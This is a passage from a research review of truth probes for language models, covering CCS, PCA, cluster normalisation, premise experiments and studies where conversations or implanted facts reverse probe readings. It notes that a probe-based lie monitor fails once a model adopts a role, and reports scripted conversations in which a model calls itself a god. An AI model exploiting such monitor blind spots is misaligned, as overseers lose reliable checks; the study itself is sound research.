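On Mistral-7B, the output usually agreed with Alice, while most of the probes still gave the actual topic. This counts against the idea that these probes only read the answer the model is about to give. It is some of the best evidence in this group of experiments for a probe that tracks facts, though it comes from a failed replication on a small model.

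Laurito and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to model size, because Chinchilla is ten times as large as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's aversion more cleanly. Probe depth could also explain it, since Laurito's group probed Mistral-7B three quarters of the way through its layers, whereas Farquhar and colleagues probed Chinchilla less than halfway through. Neither group varied size and depth separately in this experiment.

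### Professor Smith and the literal reading

The fourth experiment had no distractor and compared three ordinary ways of asking the same questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. The default prompt gives a question and an answer and asks whether the answer is true. The "professor" prompt first says that a Professor Smith received instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully and not fall for myths. The "literal" prompt gives the same instructions without mentioning the professor.

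On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with both alternatives, especially for PCA and k-means. Since the literal prompt was one of these alternatives, the improvement did not depend on a scholarly character in the text. Differences between prompts were less systematic on the other two models, and T5-11B mostly stayed at chance.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method which detected knowledge should not care whether the prompt asks for a literal reading. This is a little too quick. An answer can be right as folklore and wrong as a statement about the world, so the instruction may change what the question means. Laurito and colleagues found many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous, and their own results on that dataset varied too much between seeds to support any conclusion. They therefore repeated the comparison with CommonClaim, a different set of true and false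 statements, on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Default | Literal | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| PCA | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| CCS | 66% | 73% | 76% |

Laurito and colleagues interpret this as a change in the quality of the knowledge the model is simulating, but the first row suggests a smaller change. A probe trained with labels found the right answers equally well under all three prompts, so the prompt seems mainly to have changed how prominent those answers were compared with everything else. However, equal accuracy doesn't prove that the probes used the same direction each time.

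### Why PCA does almost as well as CCS

If the consistency requirement were what made CCS work, a method without it should give different answers. In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA agreed. Two methods with accuracies a and b whose errors are independent should agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If both methods are 80% accurate, the formula predicts that they will agree 68% of the time. The measured agreement was higher than predicted in every case. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because any two reasonable methods tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

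PCA nearly matched CCS in the original tests, which is stronger evidence. Emmons, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, concluded from this that the contrast pairs account for much of CCS's performance and that its special loss may matter little.

A short calculation by Laurito and colleagues helps explain why. Choose any direction, and let X and Y be the positions along it of the "positive" and "negative" texts of a pair. Normalisation has already made both averages zero. The variance of the difference, which PCA maximises, is then

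Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY],

where E stands for the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which is roughly what the confidence term of CCS asks for. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which is roughly consistency. If X is 2 and Y is −2, the pair contributes 16, and if both are 2 it contributes nothing. Farquhar and colleagues write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely, but on contrast pairs it rewards much the same thing. Both methods will be drawn to any prominent feature that flips between the two texts of a pair.

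In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) examined how special the directions found by CCS are, using UnifiedQA and GPT-J on datasets that a labelled probe could solve with at least 90% accuracy. Random, untrained probes averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better assignment of "yes" and "no" afterwards raises their accuracy, so 50% is a misleading baseline. CCS still did clearly better than random probes.

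Roger then ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, probes trained on all the datasets together scored 92% in the first round and 91% in the second. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that identifying the model's beliefs among them could be hard.

That conclusion may be too strong. Two probes that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 20% of the questions, so the 20 probes can't represent speakers with unrelated opinions. Roger also found that removing the direction between the average false text and the average true text reduced both CCS and labelled probes to chance. All 20 probes must therefore have relied on information along that direction. Directions at right angles to each other can share information in this way, just as a walk north-east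 makes progress both north and east. One of the developers of CCS replied that if the directions all divide statements into roughly the same two groups, they are equivalent for practical purposes. The experiment counted directions in activation space, which is only weak evidence of how many different sets of beliefs a model represents.

A bigger problem for CCS is that, in Roger's experiments, consistency on the training questions did not reliably carry over to new ones. The CCS loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by scoring every text 0.4. Some probes confidently scored both "Yes" and "No" as true for the same question, and were accurate only because they tended to be more confident about the right answer.

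Roger also found that adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" after the answer in every text made CCS much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer but did not affect logistic regression. The addition was the same in every text, so it gave CCS no new feature to separate the texts by. Accuracy fell less when Roger read the activations eight layers earlier. Roger tentatively suggests that the last layer keeps mainly what the model needs to predict the next token, which after "Mark for this question:" may no longer include whether the answer was right.

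### Removing distractors by cluster

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair, cluster normalisation, which changes the step before the probe is trained:

1. Save the activations at the last token of both texts in each contrast pair, as for CCS.
2. Average the two texts of each pair.
3. Sort these averages into clusters of similar ones. The algorithm, HDBSCAN, chooses the number of clusters itself.
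4. Within each cluster, take the "positive" texts, subtract their average and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same separately for the "negative" texts.
5. Train CCS or PCA on the result.

The fourth step is the important one. Suppose the model has a direction that combines the label with the extra word, with these positions:

| End of the text | Original position | After ordinary normalisation | After subtracting cluster averages |
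|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Ordinary normalisation subtracts the average over all "positive" texts. The distractor's value is +1 in half of these texts and −1 in the other half, so its average is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. If the clustering separates Banana prompts from Shed prompts, the distractor's value is +1 in every "positive" text in the Banana cluster, so subtracting that cluster's average removes the distractor. The signal for the right answer remains, because "positive" is true for about half of the reviews in each cluster.

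Laurito and colleagues trained on 70% of the data and tested on the rest, with these results on Mistral-7B:

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| PCA | 51% | 68% |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 94% | 85% |

Across the six models and several layers, cluster normalisation usually helped, and it helped more with random words than with Alice's opinion. But it made the probes on Phi-2 worse in the Alice experiment. On Mistral-7B, few of the ordinary CCS probes that failed with Alice in the prompt had learned her opinion. Most failed to detect the sentiment, so a probe with low accuracy hasn't necessarily learned the distractor.

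The method assumes that averaging the two texts of a pair removes all information about the right answer. Averaging does remove information about whether the last word is correct, but with film reviews the average could still reflect whether the review is favourable. If the clustering separated favourable from unfavourable reviews, "positive" would be true throughout one cluster, and the fourth step would remove the signal the probe is meant to detect. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and say it seems to hold in practice.

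More fundamentally, cluster normalisation can only remove what stays constant within a cluster. Alice's stated opinion is constant once the clusters separate her positive verdicts from her negative ones, but her implied answers about companies still vary. Among company texts, her answer would be Choice 1 about as often as Choice 2, and so would the correct answer, so subtracting averages would leave both in place. The same holds for any character who has views on each question. Laurito and colleagues say that their method does not separate knowledge from simulated knowledge.

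### Distractors that nobody added

More recently, Schouten and Bloem found the same problem without adding a distractor to the data. They used COPA, a dataset of everyday cause-and-effect questions on which CCS usually does little better than guessing. Their eigenproblem method returns a list of directions, ranked by a score for how strongly each separates the two texts of a pair. Two directions stood out on COPA. The strongest tracked whether the proposed answer was pleasant or unpleasant, such as whether dinner guests "were gracious" or "went hungry". The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes. Such a distractor is visible in the list, but Schouten and Bloem had to read the examples to work out what the first direction meant, and needed labels to check the second.

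In 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one set of tests, they added distractors to solutions of school-level maths problems, where half the solutions were correct. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt indicated that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most lost less than 5 points with extra punctuation, and less than 2 with a change of tense. The agreeing character had a far smaller effect here than Alice had on Chinchilla.

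The other tests used features already in the data. LIAR contains political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Canavan and colleagues wrote prompts that clearly asked whether a statement was correct, yet the predictions matched political leaning better than correctness for every method except combinations of several PCA probes. A probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers also failed, so training with correct labels from an easier task did not prevent this failure. On a set of online comments, most methods detected toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, and combining PCA probes did not help.

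Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalisation on some of their datasets, and it did not change their conclusions. In a side result, CCS and PCA did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when every solution in the training data was wrong, even though subtracting averages should then erase correctness along with the final word. Both methods did much worse when every solution was right, as expected.

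## Experiments that put supporting or contradicting claims before a statement

The words and opinions in the distractor experiments had no bearing on the right answer, so a probe's output should not have changed with them. Other prompts contain relevant claims, such as that a trunk holds up a tree, which makes "The main function of a trunk is support" more credible. A probe for the model's own belief and a probe for claims in the prompt should then both score the statement higher. Sensitivity to context is therefore not always a fault. The most useful cases for telling the two probes apart are those where the prompt contradicts one of the model's correct beliefs.

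### Taking a premise as given or weighing it

In these experiments, the earlier claim is the premise and the statement the probe scores is the hypothesis. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish two ways a model could use a premise. The model could accept what the prompt asserts as true, or ignore what the prompt says about the premise and rely on its own assessment of it.

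One of the prompts is a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Another version adds that the statement "December is during the winter for New York" is incorrect. The statement is true, so a model loses a reason to answer "December" only if it relies on the prompt's claim instead of its own assessment.

The way a prompt makes a claim may also matter. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the answers of Minerva-7B, a small language model, without using probes. The model answered wrongly on 18 of 25 prompts that presupposed a falsehood, such as "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?". It answered wrongly on 3 of 25 prompts that stated the falsehood openly and then asked for the truth, partly because asking for the truth invites a correction. Schouten and colleagues always state their premises openly, so their results may not carry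 over to claims that a prompt presupposes.

### Premises about pictures and school science

Schouten and colleagues used two datasets. The first, SNLI, contains sentences about pictures. Each prompt contains a description of a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water", labeled as correct or incorrect, followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet." The model isn't given the picture, so it has no knowledge of its own about whether either sentence is true.

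The second dataset, EntailmentBank, covers school science, so the model may already have learned both the premises and the answer. Each hypothesis is a claim that a particular answer to a question is correct. The premises support the hypothesis if that answer is right and contradict it if the researchers have substituted a wrong answer.

Each question comes in five versions. The prompt can affirm the premises by calling them correct, negate them by calling them incorrect, replace them with unrelated statements, replace their letters with random ones, or leave them out. The hypothesis forms a contrast pair, with one copy ending in "correct" and the other in "incorrect". The final score combines the probe's scores for the two copies as CCS does.

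Schouten and colleagues studied Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. They trained logistic regression, difference-in-means and CCS probes, and a variant of CCS designed to make the activations of the two copies mirror images of each other. They trained each probe once on prompts without premises and once on prompts with affirmed premises.

### The premise effect and the four errors

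Write s(affirmed) for the hypothesis's score after an affirmed premise, s(none) for its score without a premise, and so on. The premise effect is

PE = s(affirmed) − s(none).

It should be positive when the premise supports the hypothesis and negative when it contradicts it. The average size of PE, ignoring its sign, is the probe's premise sensitivity. Four error scores then compare other changes with PE:

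- E1 = |s(scrambled) − s(none)| / |PE|. Random letters carry no information, so they should not move the score.
- E2 = |s(unrelated) − s(none)| / |PE|. An irrelevant statement should not move it either.
- E3 = max{(s(negated) − s(none)) / PE, 0}. If the model takes the prompt's word for it, a premise labelled incorrect should not push the score in the same direction as one labelled correct.
- E4 = |s(negated) − s(affirmed)| / |PE|. If the model relies on its own view of the premise, the label should make no difference.

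Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 without a premise and 0.9 after an affirmed one, so PE is 0.4. If the hypothesis scores 0.5 after the negated premise, E3 is 0 and E4 is 1, as expected of a model that accepts the claims in the prompt. If the score is 0.9, E3 is 1 and E4 is 0, as expected of a model that relies on its own beliefs. A score of 0.6 gives an E3 of 0.25 and an E4 of 0.75. The two errors always add up to at least 1.

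### Working through the results for one model

These are the average scores from three logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, each at the layer where it was most accurate:

| Test data and training | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise negated | No premise | Contradicted, premise negated | Contradicted, premise affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
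| EntailmentBank, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| SNLI, trained with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

In the first row, an affirmed premise raises the average score of a supported hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.92, a premise effect of 0.42. With the negated premise, the average is 0.60. Putting these averages into the formulas gives an E3 of 0.24 and an E4 of 0.76, which would mean that the label "incorrect" removes about three quarters of the effect.

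The published errors for this probe, however, are 0.08 and 1.16. Schouten and colleagues calculate the errors for each question and then average them, so each hypothesis has its own starting point. The 0.50 in the table is an average over supported and contradicted hypotheses, which in EntailmentBank are right and wrong answers. If the model has learned some of the science, right answers will start above 0.50. If they start at 0.62, for example, the premise effect is 0.30 and the negated premise leaves the score slightly below its starting point. E3 is then 0 and E4 is 1.07, close to the published figures.

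On this reading, calling a premise incorrect almost completely cancels its support, even though the premise is a true scientific fact. The probe tracks the prompt's claim about the premise. The remaining gap between 0.60 for right answers and 0.40 for wrong ones probably comes from the model's prior knowledge of the answers. Some of it could also come from the wording, since a premise about a trunk "supporting the tree" mentions the right answer however the prompt labels it.

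On SNLI, by contrast, calling the description of the picture incorrect only lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.81. The model has no picture on which to base its own view of the premise, even though an E3 of 0.79 and an E4 of 0.28 would normally suggest that it trusts such a view. The word "incorrect" may have little effect on the model, or the model may treat an incorrect description as roughly right, as when there are three children in the water instead of four. A low E4 is therefore weak evidence that a model is weighing a premise by its own beliefs.

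Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, trained a linear probe to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. When they reversed the question the model had to answer, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.504, which is about chance. They then compared activations for the same input under different instructions and removed from the probe the few directions along which the activations consistently differed. This raised its AUROC under the reversed question to 0.827. The activations still contained the model's judgement, but the original probe had mixed it with information about how to express it. Even the repaired probe detects only whether one statement in the prompt follows from another, not whether either is true of the world.

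### Irrelevant premises and instruction tuning

The probe in the second row was trained without premises, yet premises substantially changed its scores. Training on bare statements therefore does not produce a probe that ignores context. Schouten and colleagues also looked for but did not find a layer where probes were accurate but insensitive to premises, which would be a natural place to find an assessment independent of the prompt.

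Irrelevant text also changed these scores. For the same probe, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90, so random letters and unrelated statements changed the score about as much, on average, as the real premises did. The errors were smaller for the difference-in-means probe (0.68 and 0.79) and larger for logistic regression on the 13-billion-parameter model (1.80 and 1.45). Training with premises reduced the errors to 0.52 and 0.58 in the first row of the table, but these are still large for text that should have no effect.

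These errors measure how much a score changed but not in which direction. Real premises mostly moved scores the right way, and the probe in the second row classified 93% of hypotheses correctly with the premises present. Random letters might raise some scores and lower others, which would add noise without favouring any answer. Still, anyone who sees a probe's score change after adding a paragraph to a prompt should first check how much the score changes after adding meaningless text.

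Schouten and colleagues compared OLMo-7B with its instruction-tuned version, using probes trained without premises. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned version, E4 was higher relative to E3, so the label "correct" or "incorrect" made more of a difference. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation. The evidence comes from a single pair of models, and it also fits the simpler explanation that instruction tuning trains a model to use the prompt's claims about each statement when answering.

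The prompts name no characters, so they contain no opinions like Alice's in the distractor experiments. But they still have an implied author who calls some statements correct and others incorrect, and the scores could reflect that author's beliefs. Schouten and colleagues say their results are valuable regardless of whose beliefs they are.

### Moving a premise inside the model

Changing the prompt shows that premises affect the score, but not whether the model uses the truth direction to get from one to the other. Schouten and colleagues therefore left the text alone and changed the activations of the premises in Llama-2-13B:

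1. They took prompts in which the science premises were affirmed.
2. In layers 8 to 14, they moved the activations for "correct" and the full stop after it backwards along a probe's direction, towards "false". The distance was the gap between the average true statement and the average false one.
3. They let the model process the rest of the prompt and scored the hypothesis along the same direction.

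The scores of supported hypotheses fell by up to about ten percentage points, and those of contradicted hypotheses rose. The effect therefore depended on how the hypothesis related to the premise. Both groups' scores would have fallen if later tokens had simply copied the change from the premise, so the model appears to use something along this direction in its inference.

The effect is modest, though. Changing the word "correct" to "incorrect" in the prompt lowered the scores of supported hypotheses by about 28 points on the same model, using difference-in-means probes trained with premises. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but information about the premise probably reaches the hypothesis by other routes as well. Logistic regression directions had less effect than difference-in-means directions, as Marks and Tegmark also found when they steered single statements. Because the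 premise's activations represented "the prompt says this is correct" as much as "this is true", the experiment shows that the direction has an effect but not whose belief it represents.

### How context turns and stretches the truth vector

A probe's score for a statement can change because the statement's representation moved along the truth direction, or because the direction that separates true from false changed. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) studies the second possibility in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

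For each statement, they used four prompts, which told the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a relevant passage. They saved the activations just before the answer and subtracted those for the false answer from those for the true one. This gives one truth vector without context, vₙ, and one with context, v꜀. The angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (v꜀ · vₙ) / (‖v꜀‖ ‖vₙ‖).

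An angle of 0° means the context left the direction unchanged, and 90° means the two directions are perpendicular. A second measure, relative magnitude, compares the separation between the true and false answers with and without context. Values above 1 mean context increased the separation.

The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. The angle between them never reached zero. It was smallest around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, then stayed level or rose, depending on the data. In the middle layers, context usually increased the separation between the answers, but by the last layer it did so consistently only in Llama, on seven of eight datasets.

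The ConflictQA dataset has passages that agree with a language model's stored knowledge and passages that contradict it. The contradicting passages turned the vector further. In Llama's last layer, they produced an angle 22 degrees larger than random letters did, while the agreeing passages produced one 2 degrees larger. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that stored knowledge and the passage pull in different directions when they disagree. The dataset was built around the knowledge of other, mostly larger models, so these four models may not have stored some of the "contradicted" facts.

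Another limitation is that neither measure depends on which answer is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors, which leaves the angle and relative magnitude unchanged. The measures capture how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, and the prompt specified which to do. Adarsh and colleagues separately trained probes that could tell true answers from false ones, and steering along the probes' directions reversed nearly all answers in three of the four models. This shows that the directions are relevant to the output, but not that a large angle means a change in what the model takes to be true.

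The direction can also change when the added text gives no information about the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared probes on bare sentences with probes on the same sentences after the question "Is the following correct?", and found that the question changed the geometry. A larger angle is therefore more informative when the comparison is with another text of similar length, such as the random letters.

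*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) took 82 documents, mostly about social bias, and gave Gemma-3-27B an opposing and a confirming version of each. A probe told the two versions apart with 98.2% accuracy, which is unsurprising because their wording differed. But steering along a direction derived from a similar comparison raised the share of answers faithful to the document from 76% to 93%, so the model was probably using a signal related to such conflicts when it departed from the text.

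### Fact-trained probes on passages and implanted facts

A probe that reads only stored knowledge should have trouble with questions whose answers are in a passage. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. They trained probes on short statements about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then applied them to answers about science passages (SciQ), yes/no answers about general passages (BoolQ) and one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum). The probes generalised to all three, and usually did better when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples.

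Bao and colleagues point out that an answer that follows a false passage is faithful to it but factually wrong. Their tests do not include cases where faithfulness and correctness conflict. A science passage normally agrees with the facts, so a probe could score the right answer highly without using the passage. The news summaries are a better test because the model is less likely to know the events, but the true and false summaries came from different collections, so the probe might have detected a difference in style.

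In the same study, probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in all six topics on Llama-2-7B but succeeded in all six on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. This is a reason for caution about Schouten and colleagues' results from Llama-2-7B, the smaller of the Llama models they used. Poor handling of "incorrect" may be partly a weakness of older, smaller models.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false versions of facts, either in the prompt or through training on synthetic documents, and then applied probes trained on general knowledge. With both methods, the probes often scored the false version as true and the real fact as false. For the false versions given in the prompt, this is the result expected if the probes detect claims in the prompt rather than knowledge that the prompt doesn't affect. But the scores would look the same if the prompt had changed the model's own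 belief.

The researchers had more success with a second kind of probe, a single direction that scored the implanted falsehoods as false and still recognised other true statements as true. They found such a direction for most of the implanted facts, so the activations usually retained some difference between an implanted falsehood and something the model had learned in the ordinary way. But the search used labels for the implanted facts, so the probe might detect that a claim was implanted rather than that it is false. Without those labels, a user would not know to look for this direction, and the standard probe would give the wrong answer with no warning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that conversation can have a similar effect, in which the scores for factual and non-factual answers are reversed.

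### Fictional and unfamiliar statements

Fiction also presents claims as true that are not true of the world. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares such claims with statements about invented things that no model could have read about. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is fictional but familiar from a cartoon. "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses names that a program generated.

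Dies and colleagues did not put these statements into a story or place any premises before them. They changed the labels used to train the probe. First they trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled either the fictional or the unfamiliar statements as true, trained the probe again on the same activations, and counted how many verdicts on genuinely true statements changed. If a group lies well apart from both truths and falsehoods, a probe should be able to include it without disturbing the rest. The results pool sixteen models, with percentages calculated from the published counts:

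| Topic | Unfamiliar statements relabelled | Fictional statements relabelled | Random activations relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| Medical treatments | 12% | 1% | 4% |
| Word definitions | 41% | 9% | 7% |

Activations for unfamiliar statements were also much closer to those for true statements than activations for fictional statements were. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters more than wording, because models recognise fiction and represent it separately but have no stable representation of factual-sounding claims about unfamiliar things. If so, a probe might give a confident score to a claim about Norminsk even though the model has no belief about it.

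Part of the difference comes from the size of the groups. The word data contained 3,500 unfamiliar statements, 2,448 fictional ones and fewer than 2,500 true ones, so relabelling the unfamiliar group changed most of what the probe learned as "true". The medical data allow a fairer comparison, with 1,000 unfamiliar and 804 fictional statements, and the gap there is still large (12% versus 1%). The fictional names also had different letter patterns from the others, which could help a probe distinguish them.

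The ranking also depends on the probe. The main results come from a method that combines information from all the tokens in a statement and separates the classes by the widest possible gap. With a difference-in-means probe, relabelling fictional statements caused the most changes in all three topics. Dies and colleagues treat this as a flaw of that probe, because adding a distant group to the true statements shifts their average a long way. That explanation is plausible, but many of the truth directions in this field were also found with difference in means. If the training data included fiction, such a direction could change considerably depending on whether the fictional statements were labelled as true.

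## Truth readings over a conversation and after wrong examples

A conversation contains claims and the model's own earlier answers, and it may gradually give the model a character to play. The earlier experiments kept these influences separate. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on plain questions and tracked their scores over a conversation. On questions about the conversation's topic, the scores reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

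### How the study measures a reversal

Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct, and they removed ambiguous questions by hand. "Yes" and "No" are correct equally often, so a probe cannot succeed just by tracking which word appears. Generic questions cover basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Each conversation also has its own questions about its topic.

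The researchers add "Yes" or "No" after a question as if the model had given that reply, and save the model's activations on that word. They do this for both answers, so the probe also scores the answer the model would not have given. They train a logistic regression probe on 90% of the generic questions, with nothing else in the prompt. Then they place longer and longer stretches of a conversation before each question and score the answers with the same probe.

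The margin summarises the result for a set of questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where q is a question, a⁺ its factual answer, a⁻ its non-factual answer, and φ the probe's score before its conversion into a probability. The sum runs over all the questions in the set. Here is an example with invented scores for two questions:

| Question | When scored | Factual answer | Other answer | Difference |
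|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | Before the conversation | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Are you software without feelings? | Before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Do you experience qualia? | After the conversation | −3 | 1 | −4 |
| Are you software without feelings? | After the conversation | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The margin falls from 5 to −3. It ends up negative, even though the probe still ranks the answers to one question correctly, because the reversal on the other question is larger. If the conversation lowered every score by 2, the margin would not change. This is useful because the consciousness conversation described below pushed the scores of all answers somewhat towards "non-factual".

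### Opposite day

The first test uses a short prompt in which the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In a scripted reply, the model plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two example questions follow, with the answers that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

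After the announcement, the probe was much worse at separating true from false answers to new science questions. After the examples, it ranked the false answers higher than the true ones. A probe trained on ethics questions reversed in the same way, and both results held, with more noise, for Qwen3 14B, a model from another company.

Lampinen and colleagues concluded that the probe was probably detecting something closer to the behaviour the model treats as correct. This is the prescribed-answer reading. The prescribed answer matches the facts unless a prompt calls for false answers.

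To fix this, they retrained the probe on every generic question twice, once with an empty prompt and once after the opposite-day prompt, labelling the answers by the facts both times. (Von Klinski and colleagues later did much the same with a system prompt that prescribes the wrong answer.) The new probe needed a direction that works whether or not the model is answering truthfully, so it could not simply track which answer was prescribed or which was more probable. This does not guarantee that it tracks truth in every context, since it may have learned to treat the opposite-day prompt as a special case.

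### What still reverses after retraining

The researchers then used two longer conversations. One is part of a published exchange in which a user discusses consciousness with a different model. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras, believed in some traditions to be energy centres in the body, and ends up calling itself a god. The correct answers are more certain for the chakra conversation than for the consciousness one. Gemma produced neither conversation, so the researchers replaced the other model's name with "Gemma" and replayed both as if they were Gemma's own.

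The retrained probe kept ranking answers to generic questions correctly, but for questions on each conversation's topic, the margin went from positive to negative. The original probe, trained without opposite day, gave similar results, so retraining made little difference here.

The model's own answers changed too:

| Accuracy of Gemma's answers | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
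|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 0% on the chakra questions means the model consistently gave the answers that fit the conversation. The consciousness result is less extreme, and the percentages are consistent with sets of only 22 consciousness questions and 18 chakra questions. The chakra conversation also slightly affected other topics. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity fell by more than a quarter, which is less surprising given that the model had called itself a god.

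On opposite day, the model answers falsely, but the retrained probe still separates true statements from false ones. In the two conversations, the probe's readings change along with the model's output. A monitor that used this probe to catch false statements would therefore work when a user openly asks for falsehoods but fail when the model has taken on a role over several turns, which is probably the more important case.

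The researchers chose which layer to probe partly by how well it classified held-out generic questions after these same conversations, which favours the finding that readings for generic facts stay stable. A layer-by-layer analysis reduces this concern. Facts became readable about a third of the way through the model, where the topic-related readings were already reversed, and the pattern stayed roughly the same in later layers.

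Adarsh and colleagues found earlier that context can turn the truth direction. If the whole direction had reversed during the conversation, the old probe would have misread every kind of question, including those about generic facts. It misread only questions on the conversation's topic, so the change was in how the model represented particular answers.

### Live conversations, arguments and stories

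A replayed script might have unusual effects because the model would never have written it. To test this, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the script's user messages with only the changes needed to fit Gemma's replies. The readings reversed in a similar way.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the truth readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. A model that went along with whatever it had just read might produce this pattern, but a lasting change of view would not.

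In a related test, the researchers added one more turn to the chakra conversation. The user reveals that the model has been under evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the scripted reply lists the model's misleading claims. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back towards the facts but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions also got worse, although the model still answered those questions with 94.8% accuracy. The probe can therefore disagree with the model's output even when nobody is asking for false answers.

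Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. In the story prompts, the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contains one. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed the readings, and one about a language model, also called Gemma, that gains consciousness changed them somewhat more. The probe therefore does not simply treat every claim in the prompt as fact. However, besides being explicitly fictional, each story was a single long reply instead of a series of exchanges, and a narrator described events without the model making claims about itself. A story told over many turns, with the model speaking as one of the characters, would help to separate the effects of these differences.

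### Smaller models, CCS and steering

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same reversals, though somewhat weaker, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Three sizes from one family are too few to establish that the problem grows with capability, and the smallest model may have followed the conversations less well. The researchers could not run the longer conversations on Qwen3 14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty prompt, which was too few for a reversal to show.

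They also ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90% of the generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. On the topic questions, these probes were mostly better than chance before the conversations and often at or below chance afterwards. Many also fell below chance on the generic questions, where the supervised probes had remained accurate. Requiring consistency therefore did not keep the probes accurate, as one would expect from the argument about coherent speakers.

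The steering experiment used a different direction, read at the token before the answer, which predicts whether the right answer is "Yes". In an empty prompt, pushing the activations along this direction made Gemma say "Yes" more often, as intended. After the chakra conversation, the same push made Gemma say "No" more often. For the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. These results show that an intervention tested on short prompts can have the opposite effect later in a conversation. They provide little evidence about the truth probe, which uses another direction and reads it at another token.

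### When a user pushes back

Users question a model's answer more often than they lead the model into a role. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied this with short trivia questions. Tran trained a linear probe to distinguish a model's correct first answers from its incorrect ones, using last-layer activations averaged over the answer's tokens. Tran then applied the same probe, without retraining, to the model's next answer, after the user had replied.

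After the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and to keep its answer unless it was sure of a mistake, 81 answers were still wrong. These came from 80 different questions, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one. Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps, rather than the truth.

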